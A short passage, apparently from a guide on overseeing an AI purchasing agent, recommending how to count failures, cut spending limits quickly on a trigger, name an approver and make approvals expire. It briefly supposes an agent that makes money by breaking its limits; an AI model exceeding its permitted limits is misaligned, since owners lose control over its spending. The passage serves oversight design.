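The definition of a failure should include purchases the owner didn't want, even if they were later refunded, and mistaken payments that only luck stopped. Otherwise the person counting can improve the record by leaving out awkward cases. A profit shouldn't cancel a failure, because an agent that makes money by breaking its limits may break them again.

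Lowering an agent's limits should be faster than raising them. The harness can lower the cap as soon as a measurable trigger occurs, before anyone has agreed on the cause. If the alarm is false, the owner loses a few hours of work. The document should state which limits apply after a reduction, who investigates, and which tests the agent must pass to regain its old limits.

It should also name the person who approves a promotion. The EU regulation gives this decision to someone senior management has designated, and requires a record of each material software change, including when it was made, who made it and who approved it. In a small project, the owner could ask somebody who didn't build the agent to check the records first. The approval should expire, perhaps after six months, so that the owner has to look again at an agent whose memory, suppliers and customers have changed since.
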